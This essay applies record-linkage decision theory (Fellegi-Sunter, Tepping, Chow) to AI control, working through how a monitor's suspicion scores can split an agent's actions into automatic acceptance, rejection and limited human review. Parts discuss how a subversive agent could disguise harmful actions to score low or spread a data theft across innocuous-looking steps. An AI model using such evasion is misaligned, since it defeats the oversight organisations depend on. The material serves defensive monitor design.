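# Dividing AI actions between automatic acceptance, automatic rejection and scarce human review

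## The three-way choice and why human review is scarce

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting on other computer systems, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text in reply. An agent runs commands, edits files, sends messages and calls other programs, often many times in one job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats an agent's direct effects on its surroundings as the one important difference from earlier generative AI. An *action* is a single step that the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. Many actions are trivial, such as listing the files in a folder. Others are more consequential, such as merging code into a shared project, deploying software, changing data or contacting a customer (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

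The organisation that runs the agent can put a check at that point. The check can *accept* the action and let it run, *reject* it and block it, or hold it for *review* by a trusted person, who decides whether it runs. Software can accept or reject an action using almost no resources, but each review takes up somebody's time.

Commercial products already make a choice of this kind. According to Casper and Mindermann's account of industry practice, OpenAI's web-browsing agent asks its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk tasks. The reviewer in this case is the customer, whereas in AI control the reviewer works for the organisation and the agent itself may be untrustworthy.

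### AI control and the monitor

*AI control* means safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI system is working against its overseers. Most checks on software guard against mistakes or against an outsider who has hijacked the system. AI control also covers an agent that secretly pursues an aim its overseers would forbid. People can want such safeguards without believing that any present system is like that, because nobody can verify that none is. According to *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), Greenblatt and colleagues set out the approach in 2023. In their tests, one team designs the safeguards and another plays a deliberately subversive model.

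The same 2023 work introduced trusted monitoring, in which a second AI model scores how suspicious the agent's outputs are and people audit the highest-scoring fraction. The second model is weaker than the agent, but people have more reason to trust it. It serves as a *monitor*, an automatic check that gives each proposed action a suspicion score. A set of hand-written rules that adds up warning signs would also count as a monitor.

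People still need to review some actions, mostly those where the monitor's score doesn't clearly favor acceptance or rejection. Casper and Mindermann describe monitors as imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attack. A model weak enough to trust may be too weak to follow what a stronger one is doing, and a stronger monitor may itself be untrustworthy. According to *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, an argument that a system is safe because of an untrusted monitor needs explicit assumptions about how that monitor might collude.

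### Why people can check so few actions

The simplest policy would send every action to a person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this "human in the loop" in its glossary, meaning that people keep the decision by reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them. This is sensible for an agent that takes a dozen actions a day. But Casper and Mindermann conclude that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them.

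Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during testing and training. Each transcript is the log of one run and can contain a great many actions. A first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then read. One person working full-time would have needed more than 75 years to read them at one minute each. The search covered old logs, so no agent was waiting for the result. In the handful of runs that Anthropic studied closely, the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, alternating between reasoning and acting with no human turn in between.

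A proper review also takes longer than a minute. The reviewer needs to know what is at stake, what evidence supports the action, what the alternatives are and why the software could not decide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes attaching all of this to every flagged case. If each review takes ten minutes, an organisation whose agents propose 100,000 actions a day would need about 2,080 people on eight-hour shifts to review them all, but only ten or eleven to review 500.

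That last number is the organisation's *capacity*, the number of reviews that trusted people can do in a day at the required depth. The definition specifies depth because a tired or hurried reviewer can always get through more cases by looking less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI systems itself wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The need for trusted reviewers limits capacity further, because someone who can tell whether an odd change to a program is sabotage is likely to be a skilled engineer with other work to do.

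Review capacity is a number of cases, so a percentage does not define a policy until somebody has worked out how many cases will reach a human, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* stresses. Reviewing the most suspicious 1% of 100,000 actions means 1,000 reviews, twice the 500 that the ten or eleven reviewers can do. In a response to a US government consultation, cited by Casper and Mindermann, Microsoft proposed escalating only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. That seems right but incomplete, because it leaves open how uncertain an action must be to get one of the 500 reviews.

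### The same choice in record linkage

Statisticians faced this kind of choice long before there were AI agents. Record linkage means deciding which records in different files refer to the same person when the files share no reliable identity number. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) reproduces a pair of records from an early Canadian project. The marriage record lists a husband named Ayad and a wife named Barr, and the birth record lists Ayot and Barr. The husband's initials match, as do the birth provinces, Alberta for the husband and Prince Edward Island for the wife. But the wife's initials are M. T. on the marriage record and B. T. on the birth record. The records may describe the same couple, with a misspelt name and a misread letter, or two different couples.

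The statistician can declare a *link* (the same couple), a *non-link* (different couples) or a *possible link*, which goes to a clerk who examines the pair by hand. These choices correspond to those in AI control as follows.

| Record linkage | AI control |
|---|---|
| A pair of records | A proposed action |
| The records truly match | The action is harmful |
| Link | Reject |
| Non-link | Accept |
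| Possible link, sent to clerical review | Review |

"Link" is paired with "reject" because each is an automatic verdict that the rare thing is present, even though a statistician usually hopes for a link and a blocked action is a nuisance. Matches are rare among all possible pairs of records from two files, and harmful actions are hopefully rare among all actions.

The term "record linkage" goes back to Halbert Dunn, who in 1946 imagined the records of each person's life, from birth to death, as the pages of a book. Binette and Steorts note that Dunn saw assembling the book as a logistics problem, which birth certificate numbers and a central index would solve. Howard Newcombe and colleagues had no such numbers when they published the first computer-based method in 1959. They wanted to connect 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records. That made about 3.9 billion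 possible pairs, and since each birth belongs to at most one marriage, at most one pair in 114,471 could be a true match. Newcombe's team first discarded every pair whose surnames did not share a phonetic code (Ayad and Ayot, for example, share one). For each remaining pair, they computed how much more probable the observed agreements and disagreements were if the records matched than if they did not, and linked the pair if this ratio passed a threshold. The computer processed ten records a minute. The method found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

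Newcombe's program had two outcomes, link or no link. In 1968 Benjamin Tepping added a third, the possible link, and proposed choosing whichever of the three had the lowest expected cost. A year later Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter developed a theory of record linkage. They proved that, for given limits on the two kinds of error, setting two thresholds on Newcombe's ratio minimizes the number of pairs that clerks must review.

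No published work yet seems to connect this theory with AI control, though recent work on overseeing agents comes close. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the automatic guard on an agent as a selective classifier, which may decline to decide, and counts some of its errors as worse than others. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* reports that research on the "control tax", the cost of monitoring an AI system, includes estimates for monitoring under a limited audit budget. The theorems of record linkage and the basic arrangements of AI control are each established in their own field, but applying the theorems to agents is an inference that depends on how well the correspondence in the table above holds.

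### A day of 100,000 actions

The correspondence is easier to test with an example, which uses numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. An organisation's agents propose 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its reviewers can check 500 of them. The *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful, is therefore 0.1%. The monitor's suspicion scores fall into five bands, with band 5 the most suspicious.

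Band 4 contains 90 harmless actions and 30 harmful ones, so the probability *p* that an action in this band is harmful is 30 out of 120, or 25%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed evidence, here a score in band 4, for a harmful action divided by its probability for a harmless one. Band 4 contains 30 of the 100 harmful actions (30%) and 90 of the 99,900 harmless ones (about 0.09%), so the likelihood ratio is 333.

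Bayes' rule connects the two quantities. In terms of odds (harmful actions per harmless one) it reads:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before the evidence} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Before the evidence, the odds are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by 333 gives 1 to 3, which is again a probability of 25%. The same steps give the other bands.

| Band | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | All actions | *p* | Likelihood ratio |
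|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90,000 | 5 | 90,005 | 0.006% | 0.056 |
| 2 | 8,900 | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% | 1.12 |
| 3 | 900 | 15 | 915 | 1.6% | 16.65 |
| 4 | 90 | 30 | 120 | 25% | 333 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 80% | 3,996 |
| Total | 99,900 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | |

A score in band 4 is strong evidence of harm, yet three out of four actions there are harmless because the base rate is low. If the agents proposed 10 harmful actions a day instead of 100, and the monitor were equally good, the ratio for band 4 would still be 333 but *p* would fall to about 3%. In band 2 the ratio is close to 1, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the score and *p* stays near the base rate. Nobody knows the base rate for a real agent that might be working against its overseers, and it could be zero for months before rising.

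Reviewers can check 500 actions a day, or 0.5% of the total. If they picked these at random, they would find a harmful one about every two days. A monitor like this one makes their time far more productive, because bands 4 and 5 together hold only 170 actions, 70 of them harmful. The other 30 harmful actions are scattered among 99,800 harmless ones. Reviewing band 3 as well would bring in half of those 30, but it would raise the number of cases to 1,085, more than twice the daily limit.

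### Where the two fields part

Except in linkage for catching fraud, spelling mistakes such as "Ayot" for "Ayad" are accidents. They occur at a fairly steady rate, which a statistician can estimate from one batch of files and use on the next. But an agent working against its overseers could choose harmful actions that look like harmless ones, or change its choices after seeing what gets blocked. The 40 harmful actions in band 5 might turn up next month in band 2, and the likelihood ratios in the table would then be wrong where the organisation relied on them most.

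The other difference is that the organisation in the example has a fixed review capacity. Fellegi and Sunter wanted to send clerks as few pairs as possible because clerks were expensive, but a statistical office could in principle hire more of them or let the pairs wait. The number of pairs to review could therefore be a result of the calculation. The organisation can review only 500 actions a day, and each action on hold means a piece of work has stopped. If its limits on error require reviewing all 1,085 actions in bands 3 to 5, the 1969 rule has no procedure for the 585 that nobody has time to review.

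## Setting the thresholds from limits on error

To use the 1969 rule, an organisation first sets a limit on each of two kinds of error in its automatic decisions. The *false acceptance rate*, λ, is the share of harmful actions that the system accepts automatically. The *false rejection rate*, μ, is the share of harmless actions that it rejects automatically. In record linkage, the corresponding errors are missed matches and false matches. The two limits and the evidence about each action determine the lower and upper thresholds, and therefore the number of reviews.

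A single limit on overall error would not work because harmful actions are so rare. In the running example, a system that accepted all 100,000 actions would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) give an example in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* where one class makes up 95% of cases. With a limit on total error, the classifier is almost always right about the common class but often wrong about the rare one, so they limit the error in each class separately.

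### The rule step by step

Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, start from a *comparison vector*, a list of coded results from comparing two records. One entry might be that the surnames agree, that they agree and are both Brown, or that one record has no surname. For an agent's action, the entries would instead be warning signs, such as whether a command reads stored passwords or changes files outside the project. Each combination of entries is a pattern, written γ. The monitor in the running example reduces its evidence to five bands, so there are only five patterns.

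Each pattern has two probabilities:

$$m(\gamma) = P(\gamma \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad u(\gamma) = P(\gamma \mid \text{harmless})$$

In record linkage, *m* is the probability of the pattern among matching pairs, and *u* is its probability among non-matching pairs. The likelihood ratio is *m* divided by *u*. The rule has four steps.

1. List the patterns in order of *m*/*u*, from highest to lowest.
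2. Starting at the top, reject one pattern after another, adding up *u*, until the total reaches μ.
3. Starting at the bottom, accept one pattern after another, adding up *m*, until the total reaches λ.
4. Review everything in between.

The totals rarely equal the limits exactly, so Fellegi and Sunter use a random decision for the pattern at each boundary. At the upper boundary, for example, the system randomly rejects some of the actions with that pattern and sends the rest to review, in the proportion that brings the total exactly to the limit.

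Suppose the organisation in the example wants λ to be at most 5% and μ at most 0.05%.

| Band | *m* | *u* | Total *u* from the top | Total *m* from the bottom | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 40% | 0.010% | 0.010% | 100% | Reject |
| 4 | 30% | 0.090% | 0.100% | 60% | Reject 44% by lot, review the rest |
| 3 | 15% | 0.901% | 1.001% | 30% | Review |
| 2 | 10% | 8.909% | 9.910% | 15% | Review |
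| 1 | 5% | 90.090% | 100% | 5% | Accept |

Band 1 contains exactly 5% of the harmful actions, so the system can accept all of it. The limit on μ allows 49.95 wrong rejections among the 99,900 harmless actions. Rejecting all of band 5 uses 10 of these. The remaining 39.95 are 44% of the 90 harmless actions in band 4, so the system rejects a random 44% of that band, or about 53 actions.

The reviewers get the rest of band 4 and all of bands 2 and 3, about 9,892 actions a day, of which about 42 are harmful. This workload is 20 times the organisation's capacity and would take about 206 reviewers instead of ten or eleven.

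### Why no other rule needs fewer reviews

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same evidence and the same two limits sends fewer cases to review. The reason is that μ limits how many harmless actions the system can reject, so each wrong rejection should let it reject as many harmful actions as possible without review. In band 5 it rejects four harmful actions for every harmless one. In band 4 it rejects one for every three harmless ones, and in band 3 one for every sixty. The organisation should therefore start rejecting at band 5 and work down until it reaches the limit. If it used the last 39.95 wrong rejections in band 3 instead of band 4, it would reject fewer than one harmful action instead of 13, and the other 12 or so would go to the reviewers.

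Automatically accepting actions spares people from reviewing the harmless ones, but each harmful action accepted uses up part of the limit on λ. Band 1 contains 18,000 harmless actions for each harmful one and band 2 only 890, so here the organisation should accept actions from the lowest band first.

Each half of the rule is a likelihood-ratio test, the standard way to test one simple hypothesis against another. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same limit on wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis rejects a false one more often. The upper half tests the hypothesis that the action is harmless, and the lower half tests the hypothesis that it is harmful. An action goes to review when neither test rejects its hypothesis.

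The two halves together minimize reviews. The system accepts a share λ of the harmful actions and rejects as many of them as μ permits, which leaves the fewest possible for review. It rejects a share μ of the harmless actions and accepts as many of them as λ permits, which again leaves the fewest possible. Because the rule minimizes reviews within each group, it minimizes them for any mixture of the two.

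This is why the base rate does not appear in the theorem, as Fellegi and Sunter note. In AI control, the organisation can therefore set its thresholds without guessing how often its agents attempt harm. But it cannot expect well-behaved agents to reduce the review workload. If none of the 100,000 actions were harmful, the same thresholds would still send about 9,860 to review.

The theorem has an exception for very loose limits. If the organisation tolerated a λ of 30% and a μ of just over 0.1%, the system could accept bands 1 to 3, reject bands 4 and 5, and send nothing to review. Even looser limits would make the accept and reject regions overlap. Fellegi and Sunter call such limits inadmissible, since the organisation could tighten at least one of them without needing any reviews.

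They also state two corollaries, which they describe as mathematically trivial but important in practice. First, when the limits fall exactly between patterns, the rule needs no random decision and reduces to two thresholds on *m*/*u*. Second, any two thresholds give the best possible rule for the error rates that result from them. For example, with a lower threshold of 1 and an upper threshold of 1,000, the system would accept band 1, reject band 5 and send 9,945 actions to review, and no rule with those error rates could send fewer to review. The random decision in band 4 therefore saves only 53 reviews a day. An organisation that disliked treating identical scores differently could drop the random decision and do those reviews instead.

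Every pair of thresholds is optimal for some pair of limits, so the theorem is no reason to prefer one pair of thresholds to another. The reason has to come from the limits themselves or from how harmful the errors are.

### What a lower false acceptance rate costs

Nearly all the workload in the example comes from the limit on λ. If the organisation forbade automatic rejection, reviews would rise only from 9,892 to 9,995. Changing λ while keeping μ at 0.05% has a much larger effect.

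| Limit on λ | Reviews per day | Extra reviews for each further harmful action not accepted automatically |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 67 | |
| 15% | 982 | 61 |
| 5% | 9,892 | 891 |
| 0% | 99,897 | 18,001 |

A 5% limit requires people to review everything in band 2, where the monitor's score carries almost no information. Even a 15% limit would need nearly twice the available reviews. *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* lists this trade-off between error and review among the basic consequences of the model. An organisation that chose its limits because they were round numbers could easily commit itself to more reviews than its staff can do.

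Better evidence can reduce both error and review. The theorem only compares rules that use the same evidence, and a monitor that better separated harmful from harmless actions would need fewer reviews at the same error limits. Winkler's *Matching and Record Linkage* gives figures from the US Census of Agriculture, where staff looked for duplicates among six million records. In 1987 they used improvised rules, which marked 6.6% of the records as duplicates and 28.9% for review. After clerks spent 14,000 hours on the review, the total identified as duplicates was 14.1%. In 1992 the staff used software based on Fellegi and Sunter's model, which marked 12.8% as duplicates and 19.7% for review. After 6,500 hours of clerical work, the total was 20.9%.

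The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule, because the 1992 software also handled typing errors better. The clerks also worked far faster than reviewers could in AI control. They reviewed 19.7% of six million records in 6,500 hours, or about 20 seconds per record, whereas reviewing an agent's action is assumed to take ten minutes.

### Adding up separate pieces of evidence

A real monitor would have many more than five patterns. Twenty yes-or-no warning signs give more than a million, far too many to estimate *m* and *u* for each. Fellegi and Sunter therefore assume *conditional independence*, meaning that the signs occur independently of one another among harmful actions, and also among harmless ones. The signs can still be correlated across all actions, since harmful actions tend to show several at once.

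Under this assumption the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. The *weight* of a pattern is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and each sign contributes its own part:

$$w = \log\frac{m}{u} = \log\frac{m_1}{u_1} + \log\frac{m_2}{u_2} + \dots + \log\frac{m_K}{u_K}$$

Suppose that 40% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones read stored passwords, and that 60% of harmful actions and 6% of harmless ones change files outside the project. In base-10 logarithms, the two signs have weights of 1.6 and 1.0. An action that shows both has a weight of 2.6, which is a likelihood ratio of 400. An action that reads passwords but changes no files outside the project gets 1.6 for the first sign and −0.37 for the absence of the second, for a total of 1.23, or a likelihood ratio of 17.

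In record linkage, agreement on a rare name gets more weight than agreement on a common one. Fellegi shows that the weight is roughly log(1/*p*), where *p* is the share of the population with that name. In base 10, agreement on a one-in-a-thousand surname gets a weight of 3, and agreement on a one-in-a-hundred surname gets a weight of 2.

Conditional independence often fails. An installation script, for example, may legitimately read passwords and change files outside the project. If 0.5% of harmless actions showed both signs, instead of the 0.06% that independence implies, the true ratio would be 48 instead of 400. At the example's base rate, the monitor would report a 29% chance of harm when the correct figure was under 5%.

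Winkler found the same problem in census data. The records of a husband and wife agree on surname and all the address details, even though they describe different people. The departures from independence were moderate among matching pairs and dramatic among non-matching ones. Fellegi warns that independence also depends on how the entries are coded. If the entry for first names has one code for agreement on a female name and another for agreement on a male name, two unmatched records that agree on either kind of name will nearly always agree on sex as well. Fellegi suggests that independence might hold if the statistician combined the two codes.

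Assuming independence seems to do less damage when the evidence is strong. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be quite robust to departures from independence when the files contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 comparison by Xu and colleagues that partly supports this view. It found that modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly and made little difference when they distinguished them well. This is only mildly reassuring for AI control, because an action goes to review when the evidence about it is weak.

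### Estimating *m* and *u*

The example states how many harmful actions are in each band. A real organisation would have to estimate *m* and *u*, usually without knowing which past actions were harmful. Statisticians have the same difficulty with matching pairs, and Fellegi and Sunter proposed two ways around it. The first is to calculate the probabilities from outside knowledge, such as how common each surname is and how often clerks misspell names. The second is to estimate them from the files alone. Three fields that can each agree or disagree produce eight patterns, and the observed frequencies of those patterns give seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns, which are three values of *m*, three of *u* and the number of matches. If the fields are conditionally independent, the equations can be solved exactly.

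For more fields, statisticians use *expectation maximisation* (EM), which Winkler and Matthew Jaro independently brought to record linkage in the late 1980s. EM starts from a guess at *m*, *u* and the share of matches, and calculates from it the probability that each pair is a match. It then re-estimates *m* for each field as the proportion of pairs that agree, weighting each pair by its probability of being a match, and re-estimates *u* in the same way, weighting by the probability of not being a match. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

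Winkler reports in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* that the method worked well in the 1990 US census. The Census Bureau used EM to fit separate values for each of 457 regions, because the best values differed even between neighbouring areas. About 200 people did the clerical review in three to six weeks, with a false match rate of 0.2%. Earlier projections for a mainly manual process were 3,000 people for six months and a false match rate of up to 5%.

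During that census, clerical review suddenly increased in three regions in one week. Two keypunchers had found a way past the checks on year of birth, so nobody could compare ages on the records they had typed. The estimates from EM reflected this loss of information, which put more pairs in the review region. A sudden rise in reviews could similarly alert an organisation that its monitor had lost a source of evidence.

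EM is poorly suited to finding harmful actions. Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, repeats Winkler's practical conditions for good results, which include that matches make up more than 5% of the pairs and that the two classes are well separated. In the example, only 0.1% of actions are harmful. Sadinle also points out that EM finds two clusters even when the files have no matches. It would therefore divide a perfectly loyal agent's actions into two groups, perhaps database work and everything else, and a reviewer might wrongly label one group harmful.

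Statisticians sometimes run EM only on a subset where matches are concentrated. Bands 3 to 5 would qualify, since 85 of their 1,085 actions, or nearly 8%, are harmful. But running EM only on those bands would provide no information about the harmful actions in band 1, which determine λ.

Labelled examples seem more promising. The organisation can estimate *u* from ordinary traffic, because almost all of it is harmless. In band 5 this overstates *u* fivefold, since most actions there are harmful, but the error is on the cautious side. The organisation would think that band 5 alone used up its limit on μ, so it would reject nothing in band 4. It would then need 53 more reviews a day, the same increase as from giving up the random decision. To estimate *m*, it needs examples of harmful actions, which could come from tests in which a team or another model plays a subversive agent.

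Even with good examples, a threshold that just meets the error limit on them may exceed it on new actions. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and in each chose the threshold at which the observed error rate just met a 5% limit. The true error rate exceeded the limit about half the time. They propose a stricter threshold and show how many examples it requires. To be 95% confident that λ is at most 5%, the organisation needs at least 59 harmful examples that it did not use to build the monitor. With exactly 59, it may accept only actions that score below all of them. By the same formula, the 0.05% limit on μ requires about 6,000 harmless examples, which are easy to collect. However, the guarantee for λ covers only harmful actions that resemble the examples, and a real agent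 may not behave like the team that imitated it.

If the estimates of *m* and *u* are wrong but still rank the patterns correctly, the rule's error rates are not the ones the organisation chose, but the rule is still the most efficient one for the rates it actually has, by the corollary about arbitrary thresholds. If the ranking is wrong too, the organisation also wastes reviews. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) fit *m* and *u* by EM and use the resulting match probabilities to rank and group pairs, without assuming that the probabilities are accurate.

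Winkler reports that better estimates of *m* and *u* can shrink the clerical review region by as much as 90%. The running example already assumes that *m* and *u* are exactly right, so better estimates can't reduce its 9,892 reviews.

Accurate estimates cannot make up for poor records, either. In *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, Schnell and Weiand (2026) simulated the linkage of official registers for Germany's planned 2031 census under 1,458 sets of conditions, which varied factors such as the rate of outdated addresses. They found that some plausible conditions led to 500,000 to 1,000,000 missed matches per register, and they warned that the census might need substantial manual work.

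### Cases that depend on each other

The rule classifies each case using only that case's evidence. Sadinle objects that this is a mistake in most record linkage. If neither file contains duplicates, a record can match at most one record in the other file. Suppose one file lists a John Doe and the other lists John M. Doe, John H. Doe and John G. Doe. The rule might link the first to all three, even though at most one of those links can be correct. The right decision about one pair depends on the decisions about the others, so the conditions for the theorem do not hold.

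Jaro's practical fix was to find the set of one-to-one links with the highest total weight, then apply Fellegi and Sunter's thresholds to those links only. Sadinle shows that this can be justified under certain independence assumptions, but prefers to build the one-to-one constraint into the statistical model from the start and treat the entire matching between the files as the unknown. His method can leave a record undecided for a clerk to resolve. *FlexRL* (2026), which describes a current software package for record linkage, lists Bayesian models with the one-to-one constraint among the established variants of the 1969 approach.

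An agent's actions also depend on each other, though not through a one-to-one constraint. An agent could copy a customer list into a working folder, compress the folder an hour later and send the archive to an outside address. Each step is common in honest work and might score in band 1 or 2, but the sequence is a theft. One suspicious action is evidence that the actions around it are harmful too, whereas in record linkage a confident link is evidence against the competing links.

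Despite this objection, if *m* and *u* are correct for single actions, the average error rates are still λ and μ, and the rule is still the best one for classifying actions one at a time. But a rule that classified several actions together could do better. It could also catch harm that no single action contains, which λ does not count.

One answer is to change what counts as a case. *A Generalized Fellegi-Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage* (2012) extends the rule from pairs of records to groups drawn from several files, with a similar proof of optimality. The corresponding step in AI control would be to score groups of actions. Scoring every combination is infeasible, since 100,000 actions form about five billion pairs, but the organisation could treat all the actions in one job as a single case. There would be fewer cases, and the theorem would apply as long as the jobs were separate.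 However, each review would take much longer, and the problem would return if an agent spread its harm over several jobs.

### Reviewers and adversaries

Fellegi and Sunter's error rates cover only the automatic decisions. Their theorem treats review as something to minimize and doesn't count the clerk's decisions as right or wrong. In the example, the system automatically accepts 5 harmful actions a day and sends 42 to reviewers. If the reviewers missed a quarter of those 42, about 15 harmful actions would run each day instead of 5, but λ would still be 5%. Winkler notes that even extensively trained clerks sometimes made inconsistent decisions.

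The theory also assumes that the evidence does not change in response to the rule. Fellegi and Sunter allow a statistician to reuse *m* and *u* on new files only if the process that produced the records has not changed. An agent that disguises its harmful actions breaks this condition. The disguise can raise the false acceptance rate, which depends entirely on how those actions look. It does not affect the false rejection rate, which depends only on harmless actions. The agent's other work and the rest of the organisation's traffic supply these in large numbers. If the agent disguised the 40 harmful actions in band 5 so that they scored in band 1, λ would rise from 5% to 45%, while μ would stay at 0.05% and the number of reviews would not change.

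## Setting the thresholds from the costs of error

The limits of 5% and 0.05% in the running example were arbitrary. If an organisation can say how bad each error would be, it can instead assign a cost to each error and each review, and choose the thresholds that minimise the expected total.

### Taking the cheapest action

Tepping's *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* applied this idea to the subscriber lists of two large magazine publishers. Each order came from either an existing subscriber or a new one, and the name and address did not always show which. Tepping allowed five actions, some provisional, and staff at one publisher estimated the dollar cost of each.

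| Action | Cost if the records match | Cost if they do not | Cheapest when the probability of a match is |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Link | 0.00 | 6.01 | above 92% |
| Link for now, but seek more information | 0.41 | 1.13 | 64% to 92% |
| Do nothing until there is more information | 0.77 | 0.77 | never |
| Treat as different for now, but seek more information | 0.82 | 0.41 | 19% to 64% |
| Treat as different | 2.59 | 0.00 | below 19% |

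The last column follows from the two before it. At a match probability of 50%, for example, linking the records costs $3.00 on average, treating them as different costs $1.30, and treating them as different for now costs $0.62.

Tepping tried the cheapest-action rule on about 10,000 orders, which gave 192,000 pairs of records in 52 classes. The publisher's existing rule, which was based on intuition, would have cost about $1,800 on this sample, and the cheapest-action rule about $950. The second figure is probably a little low, because Tepping chose the rule's actions and measured its cost on the same sample. He also had to treat the staff's judgments about which records matched as correct, because he never carried out the closer check he had planned for some of them.

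In the table, a provisional decision always has a lower cost than doing nothing until more information arrives. In AI control, provisional acceptance would mean letting an action run and having a person look at it afterwards. That seems sensible for an edit to a draft, which somebody can undo, but not for sending customer data to an outside address. In the running example, any review takes place before the action runs.

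### The rule for three choices

Suppose that accepting a harmful action costs *a*, rejecting a harmless one costs *b*, and a review costs *r*. Suppose also that reviewers never make mistakes, an assumption that a later section drops. If an action is harmful with probability *p*, the expected costs are:

$$\text{accept: } pa \qquad\quad \text{reject: } (1-p)\,b \qquad\quad \text{review: } r$$

Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when *pa* is less than *r*, and rejecting is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − *p*)*b* is less than *r*. When review is worth having at all, the rule is therefore:

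- accept if *p* is below *r*/*a*
- reject if *p* is above 1 − *r*/*b*
- review in between.

An organisation without reviewers would compare only the first two costs. They are equal when *p* is *b*/(*a* + *b*), so it would accept below that point and reject above it. An action exactly at that point is the hardest to decide automatically, and either choice costs *ab*/(*a* + *b*). Everywhere else, the better automatic choice costs less than this. Review is therefore worth having only if

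$$r < \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

If a review costs more than that, the lower threshold lies above the upper one and the review region disappears.

C. K. Chow, an engineer at Burroughs, had already developed a rule of this kind for machines that read numerals in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. In Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), the machine either names a character or withholds its decision. Chow calls withholding "rejection", but it corresponds to review here, since a person may then inspect the document. Each mistake can have its own cost, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine.

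*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) covers the simpler case in which all mistakes cost the same. Under what is now called Chow's rule, the machine withholds its decision when the most probable answer has a probability below 1 − *t*, where *t* is the cost of withholding divided by the cost of a mistake. With two possible answers, the rule agrees with the formulas above when *a* and *b* are equal. Then *r*/*a* and *r*/*b* both equal *t*, and the review region runs from *t* to 1 − *t*. The region vanishes if *t* is more than one half, because the likelier of two answers always has a probability of at least one half.

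### Costs in the running example

If we measure losses in reviews, *r* is 1. Suppose *a* is 1,000 and *b* is 10. If a review takes ten minutes, accepting a harmful action is as bad as losing about 167 hours of a reviewer's time, and blocking a harmless one is as bad as losing 100 minutes.

The lower threshold is then 1/1,000, or 0.1%, and the upper one is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Review would be worthwhile at any cost below 9.9. The table shows the daily cost of automatic acceptance, automatic rejection and human review for each band.

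| Band | *p* | Accept all | Reject all | Review all | Cheapest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 5,000 | 900,000 | 90,005 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.11% | 10,000 | 89,000 | 8,910 | Review |
| 3 | 1.6% | 15,000 | 9,000 | 915 | Review |
| 4 | 25% | 30,000 | 900 | 120 | Review |
| 5 | 80% | 40,000 | 100 | 50 | Review |

The system accepts band 1, rejects nothing, and sends the 9,995 actions a day in bands 2 to 5 to review. The total cost is 14,995. Without reviewers, the organisation would use a single threshold at a *p* of about 1%, accepting bands 1 and 2 and rejecting the rest, at a total cost of 25,000.

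Even band 5 goes to review, though four in five of its actions are harmful. Rejecting all 50 would block 10 harmless actions at a cost of 100, whereas reviewing them costs 50. With these costs, the previous section's rule, with its limits of 5% and 0.05%, would cost about 15,390. It saves 103 reviews by rejecting some actions automatically, but it wrongly blocks about 50 harmless ones, at a cost of 500.

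The workload is still 20 times what the reviewers can do, and nearly all of it comes from band 2, where reviewing costs only slightly less than accepting (8,910 against 10,000). If the organisation valued *a* at 890 instead of 1,000, the system would accept band 2 and the workload would fall to 1,085. So a small change in a guessed value can remove 89% of the reviews while hardly changing the total cost.

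In such cases, Tepping suggested looking for the classes that contribute most to the total cost and trying to split them. Band 2 contributes 59% of the total. Suppose one more warning sign divided it into a group of 8,000 actions, 2 of them harmful, and a group of 910 actions, 8 of them harmful. The system could then accept the larger group and review the smaller one. The total cost would fall from 14,995 to 8,995, and the number of reviews from 9,995 to 1,995. But a split helps only if the system then treats the two parts differently. Dividing band 4 into actions with a *p* of 10% and actions with a *p* of 40% would save nothing, because both groups would still go to review.

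Tepping also noted that the harm from an error may depend on more than the probability of a match. He proposed sorting such cases by type and solving the problem separately for each type. This matters for AI agents because accepting sabotage of a test script is much less harmful than accepting sabotage of a payment system. If *a* were 100 for one type and 100,000 for another, the lower thresholds would be 1% and 0.001%.

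### The effect of the base rate

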